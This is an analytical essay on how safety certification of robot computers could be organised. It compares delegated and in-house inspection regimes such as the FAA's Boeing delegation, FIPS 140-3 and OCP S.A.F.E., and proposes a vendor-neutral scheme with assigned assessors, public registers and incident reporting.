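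These rules work partly because the inspectorate's own group bears the consequences of a mistake. If the inspectorate passes a bad weld, a vessel can burst in the group's plant, and the group then loses the plant and has to answer to its own workers. But if a vendor's lab, such as NVIDIA's, overlooks a dangerous fault, somebody in a customer's warehouse could be injured. NVIDIA might face bad publicity and lawsuits, but it keeps the revenue from the computers.

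A closer robotic equivalent would be a large warehouse operator that inspects the robots at its own sites. It would know the ramps, shelves and lighting, and its own staff would face the danger. Its managers could still be under pressure to get the robots running before the Christmas season. Pressure of this kind is presumably why the Directive also requires inspectors to be independent of the people who operate the equipment.

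### Testing in the manufacturer's own facility

Electrical certification takes a more gradual approach. IECEE, the IEC's certification system for electrical equipment, lets national certifiers accept each other's test results. A certifier may also accept tests from a customer's own facility, in four stages that differ in how closely the certifier's laboratory supervises them:

| Stage | Who tests | What the certifier's laboratory does |
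|---|---|---|
| 1 | the certifier's laboratory | uses the manufacturer's rooms and equipment |
| 2 | the manufacturer's staff | witnesses the tests |
| 3 | the manufacturer's staff | supervises the work and witnesses part of it |
| 4 | the manufacturer's staff | relies on the results, with periodic assessments and checks |

At every stage, the certifier decides whether to issue the certificate and remains responsible for it. The manufacturer saves time and transport costs, which matters for a machine that weighs two tonnes or needs a special power supply. The manufacturer's staff must show they can do the tests properly before the certifier reduces its supervision. IECEE is a private system, not a regulator, but authorities and national certifiers in many countries use its results as evidence.

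This arrangement would suit some robot tests very well. If a robot maker has a hall with overhead lines that catch a falling humanoid, building a second one at the certifier's site would be wasteful. The certifier's engineers could run the first tests in the maker's hall, then watch the maker's staff run them. Witnessing a stopping test is simple because the engineer can see where the robot stopped. Witnessing is less useful for a document review, because the engineer can't see how the reviewer makes the important decisions. To supervise a review, the certifier would have to review some of the same documents independently and compare the findings.

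### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates far more than testing to manufacturers. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a company's employees can find that parts of a design comply with the rules, or certify that a finished plane is safe to operate. More than 1,000 Boeing employees performed such duties, according to a 2024 report cited by Aviación al Día (2025). They represent the FAA in this work, but Boeing pays them. The FAA still approves each new type of plane itself, as it did for the first 737 MAX in March 2017.

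Like NVIDIA's lab, the arrangement rests on the argument that the people who know a product best work for its maker. The 737 MAX has been the most serious test of that argument. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

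The most detailed account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, after an investigation that collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. They documented four instances in which Boeing's representatives failed to act in the FAA's interest:

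- In 2013 a representative agreed not to emphasise that MCAS was a new function, which Boeing feared would lead to more certification work and pilot training. The committee had no evidence that the representative told the FAA.
- Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.
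- In 2016 a representative asked colleagues whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what faulty sensor data would do. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.
- A representative knew that Boeing was delivering planes whose warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work, and took no action to inform the FAA.

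The committee acknowledged that not all of this broke the FAA's rules. For example, Boeing was not required to share the 10-second result. An unfinished FAA review found that the information Boeing had shared about MCAS complied with the regulations. This is probably the most important finding for anyone designing a similar arrangement, because a rule against pressuring inspectors doesn't help when an inspector knows of a problem, feels no particular pressure and has no duty to report it outside the company.

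Members of Boeing's delegated unit also reported pressure. More than 520 of them took part in a company survey in November 2016. Of the representatives who responded, 39% had perceived "undue pressure", and 80% of those had encountered it more than once. 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's chief executive later stressed that 97% understood the process for reporting pressure, but that does little to help employees who are afraid to use it.

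The committee was nearly as critical of the FAA, whose managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including on lightning protection for another plane, the 787. The FAA offices that had to certify MCAS also communicated poorly with each other. So a regulator that keeps the final decision may still decide badly, particularly once it depends on the manufacturer for most of its information.

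### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It made several changes to delegation for airliners:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can change the plane's flight path without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA may not delegate certain findings about a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.
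- The FAA must approve each new member of a manufacturer's delegated design unit, from 2022.
- Supervisors who interfere with a unit member's work face civil penalties. Unit members have to report interference to a designated office in the company, which must investigate and inform the FAA.

The first two changes address what went wrong on the 737 MAX. Under the new rules, Boeing could hardly have described MCAS as a minor extension of an older system, and the FAA itself would have had to examine the four-second assumption. The reporting rule is weaker than the one for firewalled toy laboratories, because reports go through the company first.

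The law also required an expert panel to review delegation. The panel held more than 250 interviews, and its report, which the FAA published in February 2024, contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Members of Boeing's delegated unit still doubted that they could report safety concerns openly and without retaliation. The FAA agreed with every recommendation, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for the Design* (2024).

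In August 2020 the FAA proposed $1.25 million in penalties over pressure on its representatives at Boeing's South Carolina plant (Werfelman, *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees*, 2020). When the FAA interviewed Boeing employees between May and July 2021, 35% of them raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence (Aviación al Día, *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured*, 2021). One said that design engineers "don't listen and keep pushing" (HeraldNet, *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*). The figure in the 2016 survey was 39%, but the fall does not show an improvement, because the questions differed and it was unclear how many people the FAA had interviewed in 2021.

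### How Boeing got its authority back

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The Transportation Department's inspector general urged the agency to set "specific and measurable criteria" before returning any authority to Boeing, according to a document from the Senate Commerce Committee. The FAA agreed to set them by the end of September 2025. In May 2025, it had renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years after seeing improvements "in most areas".

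In September 2025, the FAA began a trial in which Boeing staff and FAA inspectors issued certificates in alternate weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 planes. After the two groups reported comparable findings about production quality for eight months, the agency allowed Boeing to resume issuing certificates for all planes of both models from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

This comparison is better evidence than a policy document or a survey, although Boeing's workers presumably knew whether Boeing or the FAA was issuing certificates that week. But it covers the final certificate, which confirms, among other things, that a finished plane matches its approved design. The 737 MAXs that crashed had a dangerous design that had been approved, so a perfect inspection of the finished planes would have passed them. Eight months of good results therefore provide little evidence about whether Boeing's staff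 would now tell the FAA about a dangerous design.

NVIDIA's lab reviews designs, so the difficult half of the Boeing experience is the half that applies to it.

### The conditions compared

The table sets out the main conditions in each arrangement. The FAA row includes the changes made by the 2020 law.

| Arrangement | Separate unit | Approval by an authority | Who may be served | Duty to report pressure | Witness testing | Removal of approval |
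|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalled laboratories | reporting lines disclosed to the CPSC | CPSC order for each laboratory | its owner; also others, for whom it counts as independent | yes, immediately to the CPSC | not required | by the CPSC, immediately if safety requires it |
| EU in-house bodies | required | national accreditation body | its own company only | general impartiality rules | not required | by the accreditation body |
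| EU user inspectorates | required | member state | its own group only | general impartiality rules | not required | by the member state |
| IECEE manufacturer testing | depends on the facility | a certifier, under IECEE rules | the certifier's customer | general impartiality rules | all or part of the tests in stages 2 and 3, periodic in stage 4 | by the certifier |
| FAA delegation | required | FAA, including each new design unit member | the manufacturer's own products | yes, through the company to the FAA | at the FAA's discretion | by the FAA, in whole or in part |

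No arrangement has every safeguard. The EU relies mainly on limiting what an in-house body may do and for whom, while IECEE relies mainly on observing the work. The two American regulators allow these laboratories to do more, but they require reports of pressure and can withdraw a laboratory's authority themselves. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the grounds for withdrawal of CPSC acceptance?* lists undue influence by a manufacturer as the first ground, so a laboratory can lose its acceptance even if its competence is not in question.

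### Which of these conditions does NVIDIA's lab meet?

NVIDIA's lab issues no legally required approvals, so regulators have had no reason to impose conditions like these on it, and it breaks no rule by operating without them. A certifier that wants to rely on the lab's reports can still fairly use these conditions to judge the lab.

| Condition | Publicly documented? | What is known |
|---|---|---|
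| Separate unit | partly | Type C accreditation requires NVIDIA to separate inspection from design, but the accreditation certificate does not show the lab's reporting lines |
| Approval by an authority | no | ANAB, a private accreditation body, has accredited the lab; no regulator has approved it |
| Who may be served | yes | outside companies whose products work with NVIDIA's platform |
| Duty to report pressure | no | the lab must manage risks to its impartiality, but its public documents do not mention a duty to report pressure to an outside body |
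| Witness testing | no | ANAB may watch inspections; the certifiers' announcements do not mention witnessing or repeating any |
| Removal of approval | yes | ANAB can suspend or withdraw the accreditation, which expires on 2 January 2027 unless renewed |

Some of the undocumented conditions may be in place but not public. For instance, a contract between NVIDIA and TÜV Rheinland could give the certifier the right to sit in on audits. NVIDIA could easily settle the matter by publishing the lab's reporting lines and its procedure for complaints about pressure, without revealing anything about a chip.

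A duty to pass on safety problems would burden NVIDIA more, but the 737 MAX case suggests it is the most important condition. Without it, an inspector who has heard of a fault in the chip can honestly pass a robot that follows the safety manual, and the certifier will receive an accurate report that doesn't mention the fault.

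## How could a vendor-neutral certification scheme be organised?

In a vendor-neutral scheme, the same conditions apply to every maker of robot computers, and no maker controls the criteria, the choice of assessor or the decision. The scheme owner would have to make access to a chip vendor's fault records a condition of certification, because few vendors would open those records to every certifier that asks. With access, a certifier could read the records itself instead of relying on the vendor's inspectors to pass on what they know.

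The closest existing schemes certify security rather than safety. They check whether an attacker could steal a secret key or replace a device's software, not whether a robot brakes for a person. A safety scheme could still be organised similarly, because it would also have to handle proprietary chips and frequent updates. The table compares these security schemes with an ordinary private certificate and with the arrangement researchers tested on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

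| Arrangement | Who writes the criteria | Who picks and pays the assessor | Who decides | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private certifier | standards bodies and the scheme owner, which may be the certifier | the vendor does both | the certifier | the vendor sees the report, buyers usually only the certificate |
| Commercial laboratory plus public authority | the authority, often starting from an international standard | the vendor does both | the authority | the authority sees the laboratory's report, the public a list of validated products |
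| Industry body with approved reviewers | the industry body | the vendor does both, from an approved list | each buyer, because the review has no pass mark | the vendor sees the full report, the public a short one if the vendor agrees |
| Assigned assessors | the authority | the authority picks, and pooled fees pay | the authority | the authority sees everything and sets the rules for publication |

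### A private certifier

A robot maker that goes to exida or DEKRA uses the first arrangement. Its advantage is that it needs no new law or institution. A certifier can start work on a humanoid next month and adopt a new standard as soon as it appears. The drawback is that the maker can take its next robot to a more lenient certifier.

Two American plans for auditing AI developers let the developers choose their auditors. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own. An early 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have let developers choose among private certifiers licensed by the state's attorney general. Licensing should keep out incompetent certifiers, but a licensed certifier could still attract clients by being lenient, as vehicle inspectors in Chile seem to have done.

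A scheme owner could make it harder for makers to shop around for a lenient certifier without taking over the payments. It could require makers to register each assessment before the work starts. If a maker then switched certifiers halfway, the first would have to give its unresolved findings to the second. The second certifier could still be lenient, but it could not claim to be unaware of those findings.

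### A laboratory tests and a public authority decides

FIPS 140-3 is the American standard for *cryptographic modules*, the chips or programs that encrypt data and guard keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual*, the vendor submits its module to an accredited laboratory of its choice. The laboratory reviews the documents and source code, tests the module and reports to the two agencies. NIST's *Modules In Process* explains that officials then question the laboratory, which may have to do more testing. They issue a certificate once they are satisfied.

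The vendor pays the laboratory, much as a robot maker pays a certifier. But a lenient laboratory still has to get its report past officials who don't need the vendor's business, and it faces penalties for submitting a module that doesn't conform. The laboratory has to pay the authority's fee before the review begins, so the officials' verdict doesn't affect it.

To prevent conflicts of interest, NIST does not allow a laboratory to test a module if the laboratory designed or built any part of it, wrote any of the original documentation, or has "any ownership or vested interest" in it. The laboratory's management must also be completely separate from the vendor's. A similar rule for robots would almost certainly bar NVIDIA's lab from testing any robot that contains an NVIDIA computer.

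The authority's experts also help accredit the testing laboratories, and every tester has to pass an exam of about 100 questions. This seems better than leaving an accreditation body to judge competence alone, because the people who read the test reports know which mistakes keep coming up.

Anyone can challenge a validation, including a competitor or an academic. The challenge must be signed and objective, and it must name the test requirement that the module allegedly fails. NIST forwards it to the laboratory that tested the module, waits for that laboratory's opinion and then decides. A robot scheme should also let anyone challenge a certification, but it should send the challenge to a different laboratory, since the first has a reason to defend its own work.

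Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products, divides the work in a similar way. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product and a national body certifies it. The vendor writes a *security target*, which lists the claims the laboratory must check. A vendor can therefore leave out an inconvenient threat and still get a certificate. Groups of governments or users can prevent this by writing a *protection profile*, a common set of requirements for one kind of product. For example, a profile for humanoid warehouse robots could require every maker to test with kneeling workers.

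Under either framework, an official reading a report may not notice that a laboratory did a test badly but described it well. A cryptographic module also has a defined boundary, while a humanoid's safety depends on its battery, its joints and the floor it walks on.

### An industry body approves the reviewers

In 2023 the Open Compute Project (OCP), an association of data-centre operators and their suppliers, launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme, which it created with Microsoft and Google. Until then, each operator had commissioned its own reviews of a device's *firmware*, the built-in software that runs the hardware, so a vendor might have had to show the same source code to reviewers for several customers.

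Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), vendors pick a reviewer from an approved list and agree on the scope with them. A technical committee approves the reviewers, giving most weight to sample reports. New reviewers spend a year on probation, and later approvals last one to three years. The committee can revoke an approval at any time, for instance if a reviewer endorses firmware with a built-in password. Reviewers may not be controlled by a company they audit or have ties to a firm that sells ways of breaking into computers.

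The review has three scopes. The first covers source code and architecture, the second adds the boundaries between parts of a device, and the third adds physical attacks. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes a test of the third kind, in which reviewers induced faults in a device's main chip to get around its check on new firmware. The reviewers quickly showed that such attacks were plausible. Functional safety engineers use a similar form of fault injection, so the same laboratory might be able to do both kinds of test.

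A S.A.F.E. review has no pass mark. The reviewer lists the weaknesses with a severity score, and each buyer decides whether to accept them. This is useful for a company like Microsoft, which has specialists to interpret the scores, but much less useful for an employer with one warehouse. The "OCP S.A.F.E. Approved" label doesn't help such an employer either. Products receive it when their reviews are published, according to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, but a published review may still list unresolved problems.

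The vendor also controls publication. It can delay a report while it fixes a fault, or never publish it. The reviewer's only recourse is to refuse to issue the short public report if the vendor has withheld too much information.

AMD's Instinct MI300X, an AI accelerator (a specialised processor that trains and runs AI models), has had a S.A.F.E. review. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) named AMD among the first companies to "prototype" a short public audit. Other accelerators may have had reviews that their vendors kept private. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) disclosed three flaws in the MI300X's management controller, one of high severity. It is unclear whether the 2023 review covered that controller, so the flaws don't show that the reviewer missed anything, but they do show why buyers need to know which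 parts a review covered.

There is better evidence that the reviews find real problems. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks firmware before it runs, and the developers addressed them before the report came out. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, so NVIDIA has some experience of outside reviewers publishing faults in a design it supports.

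Who controls the industry body matters as much as who does the reviews. In 2022, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Intel held four of its seven board seats (Lagar-Cavilla, 2022, *Setting the Security Standard for OCP Hardware*). Three of those companies buy huge amounts of hardware, so they have a reason to want strict reviews, but all four also design chips. IOActive, one of the reviewers, helped write the requirements that reviewers have to meet. A robot scheme would need board seats for employers, insurers and workers, because they suffer when a robot fails and don't sell computers.

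Buyers can give robot makers a reason to follow a voluntary scheme, though. Microsoft requires a S.A.F.E. review at least every 12 months for certain start-up software that it signs for other companies. If a few large warehouse operators required similar reviews for humanoid robots, manufacturers would probably comply without waiting for a law.

### An authority assigns the assessor

The fourth arrangement deals most directly with the conflict of interest. It greatly reduced false reports in Gujarat when combined with repeat measurements. For robots, the authority would pick a laboratory at random from those that have the right scope and no ties to the maker or its chip supplier.

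Suppose, for illustration, that 40 new robot models a year each need an assessment costing €100,000, and that the authority has a second laboratory repeat part of the work on eight of them at €50,000 each. The total is €4.4 million, which a levy of €220 per robot would cover if makers sold 20,000 robots a year. A start-up would pay little before it had sales. However, large makers would subsidise small ones, and could reasonably demand that any maker whose robot fails pay for the reassessment.

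Assigning laboratories also has drawbacks. If only three laboratories can test a walking robot, and one has advised the maker, random assignment can only choose between the other two. The maker can't leave a slow or incompetent laboratory, so it needs a way to appeal. An authority that writes the criteria, picks the laboratory and makes the decision has nobody to correct it. After the Grenfell fire, the British government rejected a similar concentration of tasks.

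For humanoids, the best scheme would probably have a government authority assign the laboratory and decide whether to grant certification. An outside panel would hear appeals, and a body in which no chip vendor has a veto would set the criteria. If no government is willing to take on this role, an industry body run mainly by buyers could replace the authority.

### What neutrality requires when the hardware is proprietary

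A neutral assessor achieves little if it can see only what the chip vendor chooses to show it, so the scheme's rules have to cover the vendor as well as the robot maker.

Vendors would have to publish how their computers connect to brakes and sensors, and under what conditions their safety claims hold. NVIDIA shares its IGX application note only in confidence, but a vendor can publish more without giving away its design. For example, every cryptographic module validated under FIPS 140-3 has a public description of its security functions. A robot computer vendor could similarly publish the requirement that a self-test run at every start, without describing the circuit that performs it.

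**Equal access for rival assessors.** A simple rule would give every assigned assessor access to any record available to the vendor's own lab, including raw fault-injection results and failures reported by customers. The vendor could keep the most sensitive files on its own premises and let assessors examine them there. Answers to general questions should go to all assessors at once. NIST encourages laboratories to ask for guidance without including secrets, so that it can publish the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) similarly proposes giving auditors secure access to AI developers' non-public information.

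A vendor-neutral scheme needs criteria that any platform can meet. For example, it could require that a fault in the main processor bring the robot to a stable stop within half a second, which a vendor can achieve with a separate safety processor, lockstep or a second computer. Requiring the chip to contain a safety island would favour vendors that already sell one. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* reports that the first version of S.O.L.I.D., the Open Compute Project's device requirements, from January 2026, names Caliptra as the preferred way to meet one requirement. Caliptra is open source, so rivals can use it, but its founders know it best. A better feature of S.O.L.I.D. is that a device may miss a requirement if the reviewer can justify why it is secure anyway.

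**The scheme should keep a public register that includes refusals.** Each entry should give the robot's exact version, the scope of the assessment, anything the assessor couldn't examine, and the result. FIPS 140-3 has a searchable list that separates active, historical and revoked validations. But a vendor can fix a failing module with its laboratory before submitting anything to the authority, and listing during the laboratory phase is voluntary, so the public may never learn of failures at that stage. Robot makers should likewise be free to fix faults privately during development. Once the authority has made a final decision to refuse a robot, the register should record the refusal and the reason, so that readers can distinguish a robot that failed a safety test from one that its maker withdrew for lack of money.

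**Repeat checks.** A second laboratory, chosen by the authority, would buy some certified robots on the open market and rerun some of the tests. The maker should not be able to predict which ones. A maker that knew the laboratory always used the same 3,000 approaches could train the detector on them.

**Incident reports.** Robot makers and employers would report dangerous failures and near misses to the authority, and chip vendors would report faults in their platforms. If several robot makers reported similar problems, the authority could ask the chip vendor for an explanation and warn its other customers. This safeguard is the most likely to have helped reveal the kind of information that Boeing's representatives withheld.

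**Re-assessment after updates.** Under FIPS 140-3, any change outside the official process voids a module's validation. Microsoft asks for a new review after a substantial code change or a known vulnerability, even if the yearly one isn't due. S.A.F.E. reviewers can concentrate on what is new in a release, which works well for ordinary firmware but less well for a neural network. Retraining a person detector on images of kneeling workers can change millions of parameters at once, and the new version may miss people on ladders whom the old one recognised. An assessor can't find this by reading the changes, so it has to rerun all the detection tests, including cases the maker has never seen.

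S.A.F.E.'s short reports also identify firmware by a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If a robot's register entry included the hash, an employer could check that its robot runs the version the laboratory tested.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

All of these rules depend on having someone both sides will believe. The dispute over the H20, an AI chip that NVIDIA designed for China under American export limits, shows what happens without one. The dispute was about security and politics rather than robot safety, but it raised a similar technical question, which was whether a proprietary chip contains something its maker hasn't disclosed.

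On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways to reach or control a chip from outside) in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips but did not publish technical evidence. David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, replied in a blog post that NVIDIA's chips have no back doors or kill switches. Chinese authorities reportedly later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

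Neither an accusation without evidence nor a denial by the seller could settle the matter. An American laboratory's report would hardly have reassured the Chinese regulator, because the suspicion was about American law. A Chinese state laboratory would have had to see the design of a chip that the United States treats as strategically important. Even a laboratory that everyone trusted would have struggled to clear the chip, because failing to find a back door proves very little. The Open Compute Project acknowledges this problem in its S.A.F.E. framework, saying that documenting the absence of a vulnerability takes significantly more work than showing that one exists.

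Two laboratories, one acceptable to each side, could examine the same source code and chips by a method agreed in advance, and publish which parts they had examined and where they disagreed. This would narrow the dispute but not end it, because the chips sold to customers might differ from the samples tested. It would also work only if both governments wanted an answer. China had other reasons to prefer domestic chips, so a report that found no problems might not have changed its policy.

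Robot safety is easier to certify because a regulator can watch a humanoid stop or fall without seeing its circuits. But a Chinese buyer of an American robot computer, or an American buyer of a Chinese one, would still face the same difficulty with the vendor's fault records. A scheme meant for both markets should therefore settle, before any dispute begins, which laboratories each side accepts.

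### One humanoid, two routes

Suppose a start-up builds a humanoid robot that carries parcels and detects people using a machine-learning model on a bought-in safety computer. The left half of the table shows the robot going through the chip vendor's inspection lab and a private certifier, roughly as NVIDIA's lab works. The right half shows it going through the combination proposed above, which doesn't yet exist.

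| Step | Vendor-lab route: document | Who decides | Neutral route: document | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the assessor | contracts with the vendor's lab and a certifier | robot maker | entry in the public register | authority assigns a laboratory |
| 2. Fix the requirements | vendor's safety manual and application note, plus outside standards | vendor, and the certifier for the standards | public profile for humanoids, plus the vendor's published conditions | criteria body, and the vendor for its own chip |
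| 3. Examine the platform | the platform's existing certificates | certifier decides how far to rely on them | the same certificates, plus fault records | assigned laboratory |
| 4. Check the integration | checklists, open points, inspection report | vendor's lab | findings, sent to the maker and the authority together | assigned laboratory |
| 5. Test the robot | reports on stopping, falling and detection | certifier chooses the tests and accepts the results | the same reports, including unannounced cases | assigned laboratory |
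| 6. Certify | certificate | certifier | certificate or reasoned refusal | authority |
| 7. Inform buyers | certificate and whatever else the maker releases | robot maker | register entry with version, scope and gaps | authority |
| 8. Handle an update | notice of the change, and a new report if necessary | certifier | hash of the new version and repeat test results | authority, by published rules |

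If the robot comes under the EU's rules for self-evolving safety functions, a notified body has to examine the detector on either route.

The vendor's laboratory would probably be faster at step 4, because an assigned laboratory might first need days to learn how the platform works. The neutral route does better if the vendor knows that the chip's self-test sometimes fails in the cold, because the assigned laboratory can find this in the fault records at step 3 and test the robot in a cold room at step 5. If the vendor's laboratory does the testing, the certifier learns of the fault only if someone at the vendor chooses to report it.

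The start-up could use both, because a neutral scheme would still allow it to ask the vendor's lab to review the design first. The authority would treat the lab's inspection report as part of the maker's own evidence. The report could help the maker find mistakes early, but the authority would not skip any checks because of it.

### Cost

The published cost figures are for cryptographic modules, and a humanoid robot would surely need more physical testing. In 2026 the American authority charges $16,000 to $19,000 to review a full submission, up to $4,000 more if the review takes extra time, and $5,500 for an update (NIST, 2026). The laboratory charges separately. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the total, including consultants, can easily exceed $200,000.

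A $200,000 certification bill adds $200 to the cost of each robot if a company sells 1,000, which few buyers would notice, but $4,000 if it sells 50. A start-up also has to find the money before its first sale. This burden on small companies is the best argument for a pool financed by a levy on sales.

Updates could cost more than the first assessment. IOActive expects a follow-up review to need 75% to 90% less work on the code. A maker that retrained its detector every month would need 12 such reviews a year, which together would take 1.2 to 3 times as much code work as the first assessment. At the authority's current rate for updates, the fees alone would be $66,000 a year. Makers would therefore have a reason to release fewer, better-tested versions, which isn't obviously bad for machines that work next to people.

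### Delay

Delay is the strongest objection to a public authority, and the FIPS programme's history supports it. By February 2024, about two years after the programme began accepting modules for FIPS 140-3, only 19 had completed validation, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. The authority responded with interim certificates, which lasted two years instead of the usual five and were based on less rigorous reviews, according to atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation*. Laboratories disagree about how much this helped. atsec wrote that the queue had much improved, while Lawlor (2025), from another laboratory, thought the certificates had not significantly shortened the wait.

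Most of the delay comes from waiting for a reviewer. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for a security engine on Amazon's Nitro card shows that the module was on the authority's list for at least 377 days between May 2025 and June 2026 and spent 329 of them waiting for a reviewer. An Intel network module waited for 250 of its 341 days, according to sec-certs.

The queue has since become shorter. Lawlor counted 236 modules in process in September 2025, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 181 on 30 November 2026. Of the 13 modules listed as waiting for review, nine had been at that stage for less than five weeks. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been there for roughly a year or more, though a laboratory can also hold up a module by not paying the fee. The process continues after a module reaches the front of the queue. According to Archer's *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS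 Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (2026), the software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026. Six months later, the authority was still resolving comments on it.

A certification queue can be dangerous when it delays a safety fix for a robot. If a maker discovers that its detector misses kneeling workers and has a better version ready, a six-month wait would leave the worse one in use. The authority could let the maker install an urgent fix after a short set of tests, with the robot restricted to a lower speed until the full review is complete. It would have to watch for makers that call every update urgent.

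### Scarce expertise

Lawlor estimated that about 15 people did the work of the whole FIPS programme in 2025. According to NIST, vendors, laboratories and the authority all have too few people to handle the number and complexity of modules. A new robot scheme would need engineers who understand both neural networks and functional safety.

Some of the work doesn't need these engineers. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues) describes tools that let laboratories submit test evidence in a standard format, which should make reports quicker to check. S.A.F.E. will make AI-assisted code review compulsory from 1 January 2027. Software could also check that a robot maker has addressed every condition in a chip's safety manual, but it is harder to automate checking whether the maker has thought of every way the robot might fall.

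The authority could also borrow engineers from chip vendors, provided they never assess products made by their employer or a direct rival. Because there are only a handful of vendors, that rule might exclude most useful assignments. The engineers could still help write test methods, which other people can check before anyone relies on them.

### Trade secrets

Vendors have good reason to worry about showing circuit designs to a laboratory that also works for their competitors, but they already do something close to it. FIPS laboratories review source code, and S.A.F.E.'s two deeper scopes also call for the code that describes the chip's circuits. Both programmes keep the details private and publish a limited account. S.A.F.E.'s public report scores each weakness but leaves out the names of the functions and modules that contain it.

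The remaining risk is a leak, which no contract can rule out. A vendor could reduce that risk by letting assessors view files only on its own machines and recording which ones they open. If the vendor still refused to show a file, the assessor could test the finished chip more heavily or assume the worst about the missing part. The register entry would then state what the assessor had not seen, and a warehouse operator could compare it with the entry for a competing robot.
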